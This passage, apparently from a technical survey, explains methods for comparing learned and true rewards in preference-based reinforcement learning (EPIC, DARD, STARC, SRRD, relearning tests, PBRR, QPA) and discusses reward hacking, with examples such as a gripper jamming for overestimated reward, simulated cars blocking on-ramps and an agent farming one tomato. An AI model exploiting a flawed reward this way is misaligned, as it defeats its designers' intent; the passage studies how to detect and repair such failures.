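Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward does when the transitions come from the random policy, but the policy trained on it fails completely. The random policy rarely reaches the remote state, and the expert has no reason to go there. A mixture of the two policies does reach it, because the expert gets around the wall and the random actions then lead away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. They add that the problem isn't specific to EPIC, because no black-box test can detect an error in a state missing from its data.

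### DARD and impossible transitions

Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, it needs a reward for jumping from any state to any other. A hand-written formula can supply one, but a neural network isn't trained on impossible jumps, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. They took a shaped version of the true reward and replaced its values on impossible transitions with random noise, which no agent would ever encounter. In a navigation task with bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true one was still 0.64, almost as far as for an unrelated reward.

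Their *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) uses a model of the environment to pick next states that are actually possible:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

$S'$ is now a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. Shaping still cancels. The last term pairs $S'$ with $S''$, and although a transition between them may not be possible, the two states are close together. The noisy reward's distance falls to 0.

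On Reacher, the simulated two-joint arm, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward learned by regression with one learned from preferences. The first trained a good policy and the second a poor one:

| | Regression | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| True return after training | 82.3 | 32.8 |
| EPIC, random policy | 0.182 | 0.165 |
| EPIC, expert policy | 0.175 | 0.170 |
| DARD, random policy | 0.050 | 0.064 |
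| DARD, expert policy | 0.184 | 0.251 |

EPIC puts the worse reward closer to the true one, while DARD ranks the two correctly. But this comparison covers only one pair of rewards, and with the random policy their DARD distances correspond to nearly equal correlations, 0.995 and 0.992. The better reward also has a much larger DARD distance on expert transitions than the worse reward has on random ones, so DARD distances are comparable only when they are computed on the same transitions.

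The fault that DARD repairs barely affects PEBBLE. Its network reads a state and an action but not the next state, and for such a reward $r(s,a)$ the EPIC formula becomes

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = \big[r(s,a) - \bar r(s)\big] + \gamma\big[\bar r(s') - \bar r\big]$$

where $\bar r(s)$ is the average over actions in state $s$ and $\bar r$ is the average over everything. The calculation may combine a familiar state with an unusual action, but it contains no jumps. Wulfe and colleagues gave their networks both states. For the bouncing balls they also chose input features, such as the squared distance between the two states, that they knew would make the problem worse.

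EPIC has a different weakness with a network like PEBBLE's, which takes the action as input. Such a network can learn where the action leads, so its output can include the potential of the next state. EPIC's averages don't depend on where actions lead, so they generally won't remove this kind of shaping. For example, if people judge by regret, the network approximates the optimal advantage, which includes such shaping.

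For robots, small noise in the learned reward can make the DARD distance large. If a reward depends only on the state reached, canonicalisation subtracts an average from it. EPIC subtracts the average over all sampled states, and DARD subtracts the average over the states that other actions would have reached. When time steps are short and the reward is smooth, those states have nearly the same reward, so DARD compares tiny differences. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.02 in the true reward, and the learned reward has the same differences plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation is then 0.37 and the distance 0.56, although the noise would be too small to see on a plot of the rewards from 0 to 10.

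Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze and advise using DARD only where at least some neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards. DARD seems poorly suited to Drawer Open, where the reward is smooth and the movements are small.

### STARC and the value of an action

EPIC and DARD can also give a large distance between rewards that differ only in whether they depend on an action's random outcome. Suppose a sticky drawer opens on half of all pulls. One reward gives 10 if the drawer opens and 0 if it doesn't, and another gives 5 for every pull. Any given policy has the same expected return under both rewards, but neither distance removes the difference between them.

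Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that do remove it. A STARC distance canonicalises both rewards, divides each by its overall size, and measures how far apart the results are. The simplest canonicalisation is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

where $S'$ is the actual, possibly random, next state and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as a random one. The right-hand side is an advantage, like the one in the discussion of human judgement, but relative to $\pi$ instead of the best policy. It measures how much better action $a$ is than what $\pi$ does on average. Two rewards are therefore close under this distance if they largely agree on which actions beat $\pi$, and on the relative size of the gains and losses.

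This comparison needs actions that $\pi$ wouldn't take, whereas a correlation along one rollout doesn't. If $\pi$ and the environment are deterministic, the advantage of each action $\pi$ takes is zero, so its own rollouts contain no information for the comparison.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how well each distance correlated with *regret*, the true return lost by following a worse policy. The correlation was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for STARC. These results depend partly on how size and distance are measured. When the researchers kept EPIC's canonicalisation but used the largest values instead of the sum of squares, the correlation fell to 0.05.

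The most computationally demanding part of STARC is estimating $V^\pi$. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) objects that this can take as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. That seems fair with respect to computing time. But the value of a fixed policy can be estimated without searching for better behaviour, so a robot's failure to discover the pulling motion would invalidate a comparison made with the rollout method but not one made with STARC.

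Noise in the estimate may be the bigger problem. Skalse and colleagues tried STARC on Reacher, where the scale runs from 0 to 2 and unrelated rewards should score about 1.41:

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second, less valuable target added | 1.26 | not known |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
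| Reversed reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but errors pull the values for both the equivalent reward and the reversed one towards 1.41. An estimate of 0.9 on its own wouldn't show whether a learned reward was seriously wrong or merely shaped. Including a shaped copy of the true reward in every comparison would at least show how large the errors are.

### Missing transitions

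A researcher who has only a log of past behaviour may not be able to compute the true reward for transitions outside the log, and the log usually covers a small fraction of the transitions EPIC needs. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a 10×10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell can make fewer than 400 of them.

When rewards are missing, the sampled EPIC formula still divides by the full number of pairs, which in effect counts each missing reward as zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated this with eight states and a constant reward plus random shaping, using potentials of magnitude up to 20. The correct canonical reward is always 0, and EPIC produced this value every time when all transitions were available. The results had a standard deviation of 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.4 with 77%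 missing, when most of the shaping remained.

Their *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD) averages over the transitions that the log actually contains. The states in these averages no longer share one distribution, so their potentials don't cancel by themselves. SRRD adds four terms to cancel them. With $m(X,Y)$ for the mean reward of moving from $X$ to $Y$ by a random action, the canonical reward is

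$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &- m(s,S_2) + \gamma\,\big[m(s',S_1) - m(S_3,S_4)\big] \\ &+ \gamma\,\big[m(S_3,S_6) - m(S_2,S_6)\big] + \gamma^2\big[m(S_1,S_5) - m(S_4,S_5)\big] \end{aligned}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the states that follow $s'$ and $s$, respectively. $S_3$ contains every state in which a logged transition starts, and $S_4$ contains the states that follow those. $S_5$ and $S_6$ follow $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively. One can check the formula by tracking the potential of a single set, such as $S_1$. The term $\gamma\,m(s',S_1)$ contributes $+\gamma^2\Phi(S_1)$, which cancels with the $-\gamma^2\Phi(S_1)$ from $\gamma^2 m(S_1,S_5)$.

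The averages $m(S_3,S_6)$ and $m(S_4,S_5)$ can still include transitions that are missing from the log, since they pair states with successors of other states. But the log will contain some of them, because these two averages include all the transitions in $m(S_2,S_6)$ and $m(S_1,S_5)$. Nyanhongo and colleagues report that SRRD outperformed both EPIC and DARD when transitions were sparse, including when they used regression to fill in the missing rewards. The number of evaluations grows with $N_V N_M^2$, as it does for DARD, so two batches of 1,000 require on the order of a billion evaluations instead of a million.

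This work is unnecessary in most tests of preference-based learning because the researcher can compute the true reward from the simulator's formula and the learned reward from the saved network, for any state and action.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of training on the wrong reward. Let $\pi_A$ be the best policy for the true reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ the best policy for the learned reward $R_B$. If $G_A$ is the expected true return, then

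$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

$\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward, and $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies. If either policy makes some transition with a probability of 10% at some time step and the coverage distribution gives it only 1%, $K$ is at least 10. If the coverage distribution leaves that transition out, no value of $K$ is large enough and the theorem gives no bound. This explains how Mirage can have a distance of almost zero on expert transitions even though the policy trained on it is useless. The expert hardly ever goes where that policy goes.

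Even with perfect coverage, the bound is loose. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 with a root-mean-square of 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so no policy can have a return above 1,000. With $K=1$ and a distance of 0.07, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99, the bound allows a regret of 560. Guaranteeing a regret below 50 would require a distance of about 0.006, or a correlation of 0.9999. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it gives no useful guarantee at the distances learned rewards usually reach.

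Skalse and colleagues ask for a stronger property, which they call *soundness*. A distance $d$ is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

$$G_A(\pi_1) - G_A(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi G_A(\pi) - \min_\pi G_A(\pi)\big)\, d(R_A,R_B)$$

They prove that STARC distances are sound and that EPIC isn't, whatever the environment. This doesn't contradict the regret bound for EPIC, which they extend from optimal policies to any pair of policies. That bound compares regret with the size of the reward, while soundness compares it with the range of returns that policies can achieve. A reward can be very large even when all policies achieve nearly the same return.

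Suppose a coin flip at each step adds or subtracts 1,000 under both the true and the learned reward, and the agent's only choice is whether to pull a handle. Under the true reward, pulling is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. The learned reward swaps these values. The coin flip dominates the correlation between the rewards, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.0005. But an agent trained on the learned reward would always wait, losing the 1 per step it could have gained. EPIC's bound still holds because this loss is tiny compared with a reward of 1,000. STARC averages out the coin flip and therefore treats the two rewards as opposites.

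For a fixed benchmark, it makes more sense to measure against the achievable range. Simulated robotics tasks are unlikely to have coin flips on this scale, but random starting positions can have a similar effect. If both rewards are higher when the drawer starts in certain places, this shared variation raises their correlation, even though the agent can't move the cabinet. STARC removes this effect because it compares only actions available from the same state.

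EPIC's formula doesn't involve the environment's dynamics, so its bound also holds in environments where actions have different effects, provided the coverage is adequate. STARC's guarantee holds only in the environment used to compute the distance, and its proofs assume finitely many states and actions. STARC also provides a lower bound, so a large distance means that the learned reward badly misjudges some pair of policies. But that pair may never come up in training, so a large distance doesn't prove that training will fail.

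### EPIC on robot tasks

*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards to check whether RUNE, the paper's exploration bonus, improves the learned reward. It reports this distance throughout training on Door Open, a Meta-World task, averaged over five runs. RUNE's reward approached the true one faster than PEBBLE's and ended up closer. With 4,000 labels, both methods opened the door every time, so the final success rate does not show this difference.

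The researchers sampled the states and actions for this test from a random policy, which they chose for its wide coverage, citing the finding that EPIC is robust to the choice of distribution. Mirage is the exception to that finding, and it is worrying here because an arm that moves at random will seldom turn a handle and pull a door open. Most of the sampled states probably have the door shut, so the comparison would mainly test whether the reward guides the gripper to the handle. A learned reward that was wrong about pulling the door open could still get a small distance. Adding rollouts from a successful policy and from partly trained ones would test the reward on the rest of the task.

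Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, use EPIC to train a reward rather than to check one. Their method, REDS, learns from videos of demonstrations rather than from preferences. Each video is labeled with the subtask under way at each moment, such as reaching for a door handle or pulling the door. A program supplies these labels in Meta-World, and human annotators supply them for FurnitureBench, a set of furniture-assembly tasks on a real robot. REDS treats the number of the current subtask as the true reward and trains its network to reduce the EPIC distance from it.

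The network's reward depends only on what the camera has seen, so canonicalisation only subtracts the mean, and the EPIC loss is a Pearson distance. The subtask number stays constant within each subtask and gives no guidance there, so Kim and colleagues add a second loss that makes the reward rise as an expert demonstration progresses.

The staircase is also quite different from a benchmark's dense reward. In the drawer example, the first three steps belong to reaching and the last two to pulling, so the subtask numbers are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Their correlation with the true rewards of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 is 0.88, which gives a distance of 0.24. A network at a distance of 0.07 from the subtask numbers would match them much better than the true reward does. That 0.07 would be little evidence of how well the network matched the true reward, so it shouldn't be compared with a distance like RUNE's.

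Kim and colleagues justify the EPIC loss partly by its regret bound, but the bound requires transitions from the policy that the learned reward will produce. Expert videos lack those transitions if the policy strays from the expert's path. REDS addresses this in practice by repeatedly training an agent on the current reward, collecting the agent's flawed attempts, labeling them automatically and retraining the network on the expert and flawed data together. If an attempt no longer resembles the expected subtask closely enough, REDS marks that subtask as failed and assigns all remaining steps to it, so the agent gets no credit for later subtasks it only appears to reach.

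## Why agreement on one policy's rollouts may fail for another policy

A reward that fits one policy's behaviour can be wrong about another's, so REDS retrains its reward on its own agents' flawed attempts. A reward learned from preferences has the same weakness. Researchers compare it with the true reward in states that some policy has already visited, but a new policy trained on it can reach states that the comparison didn't cover.

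### A jammed gripper

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and the arm needs the first 10 to reach the handle and open the drawer. The true reward is 0 during those steps and 1 per step afterwards. The learned reward gives the same values, so the correlation between the two is 1 in every rollout of this policy.

The arm could also wedge its gripper beside the handle and stay there. The true reward for a jammed gripper is 0. But this policy has never jammed, so no labelled segment shows a jam, and the reward model happens to output 1.2. If jamming also takes 10 steps, the returns are:

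| | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 90 | 90 |
| Jam the gripper | 0 | 108 |

A new agent that maximises the learned reward will jam its gripper, and its true return will be 0 instead of 90. More of the old rollouts would not reveal the problem, because none of them contains a jam, but pooling a single jammed rollout with one of the old ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.03.

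The harm from the error depends on its size and on how quickly the arm can jam. If the learned reward for jamming were 0.9, jamming would have a learned return of 81, and the best policy would still open the drawer. At 1.2, jamming has a higher learned return than opening the drawer only if the arm jams in fewer than 25 steps, since 1.2 for each remaining step then adds up to more than 90.

Overestimates like this one are more dangerous than underestimates because training favours behaviours with high learned rewards. Suppose an agent can choose among 10 behaviours that all have a true return of 50, and their learned returns have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The errors average zero, but the behaviour with the highest learned return is overestimated by 7.7 on average. With 1,000 behaviours, the average overestimate is 16. A more thorough search therefore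 tends to end at a larger overestimate. This does no harm if all the behaviours are equally good, but if they aren't, it can give a bad behaviour a higher learned return than a good one.

### What each policy's rollouts can reveal

No single policy visits everything that matters, so it helps to know what each kind of rollout is good for. For Drawer Open, the main options are:

| Rollouts from | What they can reveal | What they usually miss |
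|---|---|---|
| A random policy | Whether the reward guides an untrained arm towards the handle | Anything that happens once the drawer moves |
| An expert | Whether the reward rises along a successful path | Whether failures get a low reward |
| Policies saved during training | How the reward scores partial successes and common failures | Behaviour that only a later or differently trained policy would produce |
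| The final policy of the same run | Whether the reward is right about the behaviour that training settled on | Overestimates elsewhere, and guidance for an untrained arm |
| A new policy trained on the finished reward | Overestimates that training can find | Overestimates that this particular run didn't find |

Good agreement on the final policy's rollouts is the least surprising result in this table, because the teacher had the most chances to correct the reward in the places that the policy visited often. If PEBBLE's policy had started to jam its gripper while the teacher was still giving labels, clips of the jam could have appeared in the next feedback session, and the labels would have lowered the reward for jamming. Checking the reward on rollouts from policies saved during training has a similar problem, because those rollouts supplied the labelled clips.

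A pooled agreement score can hide complete failure on one kind of rollout if the others contribute more steps, so it's best to compute agreement separately for each kind.

### When a small error guarantees a small loss

A low average error limits how much true return a policy can lose, but the limit depends on where the researcher measured the error. This is because a policy's average reward per step is the reward averaged over its *occupancy measure*, the share of its time that it spends on each combination of state and action (with discounting, earlier steps count for more).

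Suppose the two rewards are on the same scale and differ by $\varepsilon$ on average over the data. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which a policy's share of time on any state and action exceeds the data's share. The policy's average learned reward can then differ from its average true reward by at most $K\varepsilon$. Now let $\pi_A$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\pi_B$ the best policy for the learned one. Replacing the true reward with the learned one changes the average for $\pi_A$ by at most $K_A\varepsilon$ and the average for $\pi_B$ by at most $K_B\varepsilon$. Since $\pi_B$ does at least as well as $\pi_A$ under the learned reward, its loss in true reward per step is at most

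$$(K_A + K_B)\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $K$ can be very large. Suppose the gripper is jammed in 0.1% of the data, with the same error of 1.2 as before, and the learned reward is correct everywhere else. The average error is then only 0.0012. But a policy that spends 90% of its time jammed has a $K$ of 900, so its learned reward could be too high by as much as $900 \times 0.0012 = 1.08$ per step, and in this example it is.

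With this data, an average error below 0.001 would guarantee that jamming doesn't beat opening the drawer, because the learned reward for a jam would have to be below 1. If jams made up 0.001% of the data, the average error would have to be below 0.00001. If there were no jams in the data, even an average error of zero wouldn't guarantee this. When the data covers every state and action, a small enough error guarantees a small loss, but no single threshold works for all datasets. A held-out test set doesn't help if it comes from the same policies, because jams are just as rare in it. EPIC's regret bound depends on coverage in the same way.

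### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this dependence on the policy to define *reward hacking*. The term usually refers to a policy that does well on the reward it was trained on but badly on the true reward. However, it is hard to define which training rewards were reasonable to begin with. For example, an agent trained on the true reward multiplied by −1 will also do badly on the true reward, but few people would call that hacking.

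The definition starts from a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving or the policy whose clips the teacher labelled. A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a reasonable *proxy* for the true reward $R$ if their Pearson correlation $r$ is positive over the base policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In the jammed-gripper example, $r$ is 1 on the base policy's rollouts, but optimising the proxy reduces the true return from 90 to 0. A proxy that correlates perfectly with the true reward on the base policy can therefore still be hacked.

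Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let $J(\pi,R)$ be a policy's average reward per step (discounted and normalised), and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Write $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ for the new policy's gain in $J$ over the base policy under the true reward, divided by $\sigma_R$, and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ for its gain under the proxy, divided by $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Then

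$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ is from the base policy's. It is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over the new policy's steps. The theorem applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does.

In the jammed gripper example, suppose the base policy spends 10% of its steps approaching the handle, 89% with the drawer open and 1% jammed. The correlation is then 0.93, which most researchers would be happy to report. The new policy spends 10% of its steps approaching the handle and the other 90% jammed, so $\chi^2 = 0.9 \times (90-1) = 80.1$. The theorem allows the true reward per step to fall by up to 0.95, and it falls by 0.89.

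The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

In the example, the penalty lowers the jamming policy's score from 1.08 to 0.06, well below the base policy's 0.90, so the agent has no reason to jam. But the penalty also discourages a small improvement, because a policy that always opens the drawer would score 0.89, slightly less than the base policy, even though its true reward is slightly higher. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can rule out hacking without guaranteeing any gain.

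They tested both the definition and the penalty on five tasks. The table shows the median true reward over five runs:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Base policy | Trained on proxy | With penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
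| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | Small reward model in place of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Rewards standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy led to a lower true reward than the base policy's. In the traffic task, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that the cars already on the highway could go faster. Human drivers rarely stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the problem did not show up in the base policy's behaviour.

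The results with the penalty are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one requires the true reward. Only the chatbot's proxy was learned from preferences. The other four proxies were written by hand, so their faults may differ from those of a network fitted to preference labels.

The experiments also show that two policies with similar actions can reach very different states. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy led to blood glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, if a robot arm moves 1 mm further to the left at each step and nothing corrects it, after 100 steps it will be 10 cm from where it would have been. A researcher should therefore compare the states that the old and new policies reach to judge whether a check made on the old policy still applies to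 the new one.

### Training a new agent on the finished reward

The *relearning test* is the most direct way to check whether a learned reward fails for another policy. A researcher freezes the finished reward model, trains a new agent on it from scratch and measures that agent's true return. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) calls the new agent the *relearner* and the agent trained alongside the reward the *sampler*. PEBBLE's published scores come from samplers.

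If only the sampler is needed, the learned reward can be discarded. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method used this way has learned a policy rather than a reward. To count as a reward, what it learns should also be able to train an agent with a different architecture or a better algorithm.

Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. A Bradley-Terry teacher labelled 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, and they learned rewards from these labels with a method close to PEBBLE but without its warm-up. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the sampler trained between feedback sessions, so its total training also varied, and the totals included 1 million and 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, which gave 50 relearners per setting.

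Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. Someone who looked only at the sampler's true return would have picked the reward that was worst at training new agents.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the choice of clips. In the run with 8 million steps that they examined, most labelled clips showed good running because the sampler soon became competent. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. A reward model trained on few clips of bad running may give an untrained agent little useful guidance. This explanation seems plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by adding clips of bad running to the larger run.

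A relearner's low true return, like any other policy's, can come from a flawed learned reward or from failed training. Comparing the relearner's and sampler's returns under the finished reward helps tell which. If the relearner has a higher learned return than the sampler but a lower true one, the learned reward overestimates the relearner's behavior, as it did the jamming agent's. If both of its returns are lower, its training failed to optimize the learned reward. Training several agents from scratch on the true reward would show how often this happens even with a correct reward.

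In a smaller experiment, McKinney and colleagues removed this ambiguity by calculating a nearly optimal policy for the learned reward instead of training one. A wall with a narrow gap divided a 20×20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed inside, so the labels gave little information about the outside. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. Averaging five networks barely changed the samplers' performance, but every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler.

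The single networks had false peaks outside, which McKinney and colleagues call *reward delusions*. Averaging lowers a false peak if the other networks don't share it. If one network outputs 1.2 for a jammed gripper and four others output 0.3, the average is 0.48, and jamming no longer scores higher than opening the drawer. But all five networks learn from the same labels, so averaging can't remove an error that the labels encourage.

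The relearning test can also disagree with EPIC. On a 10×10 grid where the agent had to reach a corner, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards started to rise after 400,000 training steps, but the relearners still did well. The errors were presumably in places that the best policy has no reason to visit. The relearning test is the better guide to training in that grid, but the rising distance might matter if someone reused the reward in a different grid.

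These experiments are small, and HalfCheetah's true reward is nearly linear in the network's inputs. McKinney and colleagues warn that using more networks and training the sampler less, which helped here, may not help in larger tasks.

### Repairing a reward where the new policy goes

If a relearner finds an overestimate, the natural next step is to show its behaviour to the teacher. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn this into a method called *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR). It starts from a flawed hand-written reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

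1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a fixed *reference policy*, which doesn't need to be good.
3. Have the teacher compare each of the policy's trajectories with each of the reference's.
4. Refit $g$ to all the labels so far, then return to step 1.

In the jammed-gripper example, the policy trained on the learned reward would jam. If the reference policy opens the drawer, the teacher prefers the reference, although the learned returns are 108 for jamming and 90 for opening. The correction could fix the order by raising the reward for opening or by lowering the reward for jamming. PBRR favours lowering through two penalties in its loss:

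$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for the corrected reward, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory. The loss penalizes any change on the pairs in $\mathcal{D}^+$, which the original reward already ordered correctly. On the remaining pairs, $\mathcal{D}^-$, it penalizes only changes to the preferred trajectory. The repair with the smallest penalty is therefore to subtract a little more than 18 from the return for jamming, or 0.2 per jammed step. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as labels accumulate, in case the original reward is wrong in other ways.

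The tests used four of the tasks in the table above, with the tomatoes rearranged. PBRR matched or outperformed every competing method within the label budgets tested. One of those methods learned a reward from scratch with an ensemble of five networks. Its result on the tomato grid is a real example of the problem illustrated by the jammed gripper. In about 1,800 labelled comparisons, trajectories that entered more tomato cells were always better, so the networks learned to reward entering a tomato cell. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The agent trained on the learned reward stayed at one tomato and repeatedly collected reward for it. Averaging the networks didn't help, because they had all learned the same mistake from the labels.

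Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then applied the relearning test to their repaired rewards, with new random seeds and longer training. New agents reached a nearly optimal true return in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. Longer training gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task the true return eventually fell when training ran well past the number of steps used in the repair.

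They recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible when using such a reward, but it means that the insulin reward still contained an overestimate that the shorter training runs hadn't reached. Passing a relearning test shows only that the reward works with one algorithm for one length of training. It is worth continuing the test for several times the usual length and plotting the true and learned returns throughout, because a widening gap shows when the agent starts to exploit an error.

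Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference to PBRR's results. This suggests that it matters more for the reference policy to visit different states from the trained policy than to perform well. Even a reference arm that only waves about would help correct the learned reward for jamming. Both arms have a true return of 0, so a Bradley-Terry teacher would prefer each about half the time, and fitting those labels would bring their learned returns closer together.

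Comparing the trained policy only with itself can fail badly. On the tomato grid, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the approach of *Residual Reward Models*, which also learns a correction but takes both trajectories in each pair from the current policy. The agent headed for the sprinkler, and the preferred trajectories were those that passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for those tomatoes, so the next policy took the same route. The agent never visited the other tomatoes, so the labels never covered them. *Residual Reward Models* reported good results on robot tasks, perhaps because its hand-written rewards already led the arm most of the way to the goal.

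### When accuracy near the current policy matters more

The discussion so far supports checking the reward as broadly as possible, but broad accuracy can be the wrong target during training. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that methods that choose the most informative clips for the reward model often do little better than random choice. The paper's explanation is that these clips tend to show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. If an arm is learning to grip the handle, a label comparing two clips of it swinging above the table may improve the reward model overall without helping the arm learn to grip.

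Their method, QPA, queries the teacher only about recent behaviour, using clips picked at random from the last 10 trajectories in most tasks and the last 30 in Drawer Open. It also draws half of the policy's training data from these recent trajectories and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones.

A simple bound supports the idea. Suppose the learned reward is off by $\varepsilon$ on average over the steps that the current policy takes, and the agent's value network adds an average error of $\alpha$. Then the average error in the estimated value of the policy's actions is at most

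$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the reward contributes at most 1. The bound has no factor like $K$ because it concerns the same policy that supplied the steps. For the same reason, it gives no guarantee about a policy that does something new. To improve, the agent has to know whether an action it seldom takes would be better, and the average over its usual actions gives little information about that. Soft actor-critic partly compensates by keeping its actions random, so recent trajectories include small departures from the usual behaviour. QPA did worse when Hu and colleagues removed the incentive for randomness.

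One demonstration of the problem used a task where a point has to cross a square to reach a goal, with only eight labels in total. Most of PEBBLE's queries covered places that the current policy no longer visited, whether it chose clips at random or by the disagreement between its networks. It learned much faster when the queries used recent clips. The resulting reward could differ from the true one, which was the negative distance to the goal, but it penalised detours more strictly. A researcher who compared it with the true reward over the whole square might therefore have judged it worse, although it trained the better policy.

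Hu and colleagues considerably improved PEBBLE's performance on three simulated walking and running tasks by changing only how it chose clips. QPA performed worse when it drew 20% or 50% of its queries from the entire store of past behaviour instead of from recent trajectories. The evidence from robot arms is much weaker. In Drawer Open with 3,000 labels, the complete QPA method succeeded 65% of the time and PEBBLE 58%, with standard deviations of more than 40 percentage points over five runs.

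Recent clips also seem a poor choice for the tomato grid, where comparing the current policy with itself kept the agent near the sprinkler. The two findings are compatible if the usefulness of recent clips depends on whether the policy's own exploration finds better behaviour. A walker that makes random changes to its gait will sometimes walk a bit better, and the teacher can reward that. An agent already getting high reward at the sprinkler has little incentive to leave. PBRR also collects preferences on the current policy's behaviour, but it adds a comparison with behaviour from outside that policy.

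A learned reward that is accurate only near the current policy's behaviour is safest while the teacher is still giving labels. If the policy moves into behaviour whose reward is overestimated, it will produce clips of that behaviour for the next labelling session. In Hu and colleagues' Drawer Open experiment, the teacher gave 30 labels every 5,000 steps, so the 3,000 labels ran out after about 500,000 steps. The policy then kept training on a reward that new labels could no longer correct. For a checkpoint saved before the labels ran out, the relevant check is agreement with the true reward on the current policy's rollouts and slight variations of them, and a poor score over a wide range of behaviour may be harmless. The final checkpoint also needs the wide-range check and a relearning test, especially if another agent will train on it.

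## Finding the cause of a mismatch in manipulation tasks

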